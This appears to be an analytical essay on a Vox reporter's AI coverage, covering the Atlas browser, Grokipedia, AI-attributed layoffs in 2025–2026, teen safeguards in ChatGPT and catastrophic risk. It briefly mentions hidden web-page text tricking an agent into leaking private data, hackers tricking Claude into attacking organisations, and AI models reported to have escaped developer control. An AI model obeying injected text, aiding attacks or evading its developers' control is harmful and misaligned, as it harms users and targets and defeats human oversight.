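One good reason to release software early is that its makers can't predict how people will use it. Simo recalled that OpenAI was unsure what people would do with ChatGPT when it first came out, and that the company had since learned what to build from the feedback of hundreds of millions of users. When OpenAI closed Atlas, it similarly said it was using what it had learned to build a better browser into ChatGPT, so the people who had moved their bookmarks and passwords to Atlas had in effect helped test its replacement.

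Estes is fairly patient with Atlas, perhaps more so than many of his readers would be. He had spent many hours learning how chatbots worked, and by October 2025 he was finding new uses for them every day.

He was right to be less patient with Grokipedia, though his dislike of Musk's politics is plain in the article. Heidenblad contrasted Silicon Valley's habit of learning by trial and error with the academic practice of building trust and scholarship over long periods. Trial and error works much better when users can recognize the errors, as when someone asks an agent for sunscreen and sees shampoo in the cart. People consult an encyclopedia because they don't already know the answer, so they will have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

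This also suggests that Estes's criticism of Atlas was too mild in one respect. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the user may not notice that either. OpenAI disclosed the danger on launch day, but it still offered the agent to paying customers and left them to decide how much to trust it with.

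## How far does he accept what AI companies say?

Estes could install Atlas and find out within days whether it worked, but he couldn't do the same with a company's claim that AI was doing its employees' jobs, or an executive's forecast that it soon would. He discussed both in an interview with Neil Thompson, a principal research scientist at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, which Vox published on November 28 as *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025).

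### The layoffs of October 2025

Estes opened with the news that American employers had announced over 150,000 layoffs in October, the worst October in more than two decades. He wrote that about 50,000 of those were attributed to AI.

The second figure is wrong. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 153,074 announced job cuts for October in its *October Challenger Report* (2025). Employers cited AI for 31,039 of them. Estes seems to have used the total for the first ten months of the year, 48,414, by mistake. The error raises AI's share of October's cuts from about a fifth to about a third. Fortune (2025) had reported both numbers correctly three weeks earlier.

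Over the ten months, employers attributed about 4% of announced job cuts to AI. They attributed six times as many to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. But nearly two-thirds of the year's job cuts attributed to AI came in October, so Estes had good reason to ask whether something had changed.

Even the correct figure depends on what employers say, because Challenger records the reason a company gives for a cut, which doesn't establish that software took over the work. Estes was more careful about the companies' explanation than about the number. He wrote that it was too soon to tell how much AI was really to blame, "even if companies are blaming AI in public statements".

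### Two claims about different years

Estes then cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He compared it with a study by researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution and asked, "So, which is it?" The researchers had argued that AI was disrupting the labor market no more than personal computers or the internet had. They thought recent graduates were struggling because of conditions in particular industries.

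Both claims could be true, because the researchers had measured what had happened by 2025, while Amodei was talking about the future. When he spoke to Axios that May, he gave his forecast a window of one to five years, so it could still come true as late as 2030. Estes left out that window, which makes the two claims look more opposed than they are.

The researchers tracked how quickly the mix of occupations changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and compared it with the years when computers and the internet were spreading. If customer service shrank from 3% of all workers to 2% while nursing grew from 3% to 4%, for example, the mix would have shifted by one percentage point. They found that the mix wasn't shifting far faster than in those earlier periods, as it should have been if AI were wiping out whole lines of work.

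This is a good way to detect a large upheaval, but it can miss changes within an occupation. If software companies hire experienced programmers in place of young ones, programming's share of the workforce stays the same.

### Why a company might blame AI

Thompson guessed that AI was spreading through the economy and probably taking over some customer service jobs, because it was very good at those tasks. But he would have been surprised if it could do enough work to explain the number of layoffs. He suspected that some employers had decided to cut jobs anyway and put part of the blame on AI, and that others were cutting early to push their businesses toward AI and see what happened.

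Estes told readers that Thompson's work had pushed back on the idea that AI will take everyone's job, so they knew Thompson was a skeptic. Thompson also offered the explanation as a guess. It is plausible, because an employer can gain from blaming AI whether or not the technology works.

Many firms hired too many people during the pandemic. Attributing layoffs to AI rather than to overhiring makes a chief executive sound modern and efficient. In *Layoffs Cannot Prove the Efficacy of AI*, deBoer argues that it also lets managers avoid responsibility for poor planning. This practice is called "AI washing".

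Cutting staff early saves the company wages at once, and the remaining staff have to find uses for AI because there are fewer of them. But if the AI can't do the work, the company has to hire again. deBoer points out that companies have often retreated from automation, and his examples include customer service chatbots, the use of AI that Thompson found most convincing.

Companies can also lay people off because of AI even when AI does none of their work. According to *Improving Employee Skills With AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Oracle laid off 21,000 employees to move resources to AI. A software company may cut its payroll to pay for data centers. Calling Oracle's layoffs "AI-driven" is accurate, but they aren't evidence that a chatbot can replace an Oracle employee.

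Amodei's incentives are less clear. If Claude could replace half of a company's junior office staff, the company should be willing to pay a great deal for it, and investors should value Anthropic accordingly. But the same forecast frightens the public and invites regulation. Other people with money in AI predict the opposite. Tawil's map of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment puts Amodei among "the alarmed" and the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan among "the excited", who expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and also has customers to reassure, previously told Platformer that the "last mile" of human labor will resist automation, according to its article *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*.

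A financial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show which forecasts are wrong. Estes gave Amodei's job title and left readers to work out his financial interest in the prediction. A sentence explaining it would have helped, especially since Estes was so alert in the same column to the motives of companies laying people off.

### What the 2026 evidence adds

The Yale researchers updated their work early in 2026 and still found no major disruption. People who had lost jobs with many tasks that AI could do were not staying unemployed for longer than before. Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, told Fortune (2026) that "it just doesn't seem like there's major macroeconomic effects here". In May, unemployment was still under 5%, according to The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026).

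Layoffs did not stay at October's level either. Employers announced 108,435 cuts in January and 48,307 in February, according to Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High*. February's total was less than a third of October's.

AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, examined individual cases and found support for Thompson's suspicion. Snap's cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented reality division. If AI were replacing workers, the cuts should have fallen on programmers and similar staff across the company. Snap had also lost money every year since it went public in 2017. When Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, journalists connected the two, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". The newsletter found a similar mismatch between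 the AI explanation and the facts in every story it examined about AI-driven layoffs of software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor had long argued that AI would change work slowly, so they were looking for such mismatches, but the details of the cuts still count against blaming AI.

The best evidence on the other side concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among early-career workers in software development and customer service has fallen notably since ChatGPT's launch. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, according to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR with data into 2026. A measure of the occupational mix can miss this kind of change.

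It also fits the early stages of Amodei's forecast, which was about entry-level jobs. But other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so employers could hardly have reorganized around it that year. AI may well have deepened a slump in junior hiring that began for other reasons.

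Estes's "too soon to tell" was therefore the right judgment in 2025, and Thompson's mixed explanation has held up well, but neither disproves Amodei. Most of this evidence comes from the first half of 2026, and models have improved a lot since then. Molly Kinder, a Brookings researcher who worked on the original study with Yale, was worried enough to leave her job to work on helping people displaced by AI, according to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*.

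### What a customer can check

Estes is most skeptical when a company makes a promise to its users. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a different version of ChatGPT for teenagers and said it would use age prediction to keep them off the standard one. It also introduced parental controls with time limits and alerts, as Quartz's *ChatGPT has come to its YouTube moment* describes. The verdict in Estes's article on the subject was that OpenAI still wasn't doing enough.

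A reporter can check promises like these from the outside. Researchers had found that ChatGPT could give dangerous advice about drugs and self-harm even to users who said they were minors, and anyone with an account can repeat the test. Prices are just as easy to check. Privacy is harder, but a reporter can read the settings and consult a specialist, as Estes did for DeepSeek. These checks are more useful than forecasts about superintelligence to a reader deciding whether to pay $20 a month for a chatbot or let a child use one.

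The method works badly for models that the public can't use. In spring 2026, Anthropic held back a model that it considered dangerous. A comment quoted in *AI #162* pointed out that cost also seemed to be blocking the release, since Anthropic had called the model very expensive to serve. Again a company had two possible reasons for one decision, and the more flattering one got the attention. A reporter who follows prices might have noticed the cost, but he couldn't have tried the model to see how dangerous it was.

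Customers mostly can't see safety testing either, and someone could have used ChatGPT every day in the summer of 2026 without noticing anything wrong. That August, OpenAI published a document on outside cybersecurity evaluations involving its models, during an argument over AI models that had escaped their developers' control. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) summarized the responses. Garrison Lovely wanted companies to disclose the models they use internally, and a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

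Some regulation does affect customers directly. Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require parental controls and restrict children under 13 to family accounts, which is close to the subject of Estes's article on teenagers. But the government was also deciding who could access dangerous AI capabilities. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim objected that the White House was making these decisions alone and improvising.

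### Catastrophic risk and his colleagues at Vox

Estes doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, meaning the danger that AI could help kill very large numbers of people or that humans could lose control of it, in his pieces on DeepSeek, Atlas and Grokipedia, or in his introduction to the Thompson interview. He comes closest in the introduction, where he says it is too soon to tell whether AI will be more transformative than past technological revolutions. He may have addressed the subject elsewhere.

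Other writers at Vox often cover the dangers of AI. In late 2025, Vox published Joshua Keating's piece on hackers who had tricked Claude into attacking companies and governments, and Eric Levitz's "The most likely AI apocalypse". The following February, Vox listed two articles close together, one by Levitz on a doom scenario that had frightened Wall Street and one by Estes on how to use AI for your taxes.

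Shayna Korol is a closer comparison, because she also questions dramatic claims. In her April 2026 Vox essay, *No, AI is not the end of the world*, she makes what she calls the case for AI realism. She does so by discussing Daniel Roher's film *The AI Doc*, in which Roher, whose wife is pregnant with their first child, interviews people who expect disaster from AI and people who expect wonders. Korol is interested in what people believe about AI and how those beliefs are changing, and she thinks the film came too late. Estes asks a more practical question about jobs, which he put to a researcher who studies automation.

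Korol is a realist, but she doesn't ignore the danger. She had written the previous fall about AI's potential to help create biological weapons and whether it could also help build safeguards. A reader can doubt that AI will end the world and still want to know how a company tests for that risk.

There is a good case for Estes leaving AI's catastrophic risks to colleagues. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes expertise that he doesn't claim to have, and he couldn't find out by using a chatbot for a weekend. A shallow paragraph on extinction in a browser review wouldn't help readers, who can read about the risk elsewhere on Vox.

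That division of labor works less well when the risk affects the race itself. In September 2026, researchers at leading labs warned that unchecked development could pose an existential risk. Gil (2026) reported in *Barack Obama* that the former president was encouraged to see the heads of the major labs agree on the need to slow down. Estes's articles on DeepSeek and Atlas came out well before these statements, so he can't be faulted for leaving them out. But a reporter who explains why AI companies release products so quickly would now have to explain why their leaders say they should slow down, and judge whether to believe them.
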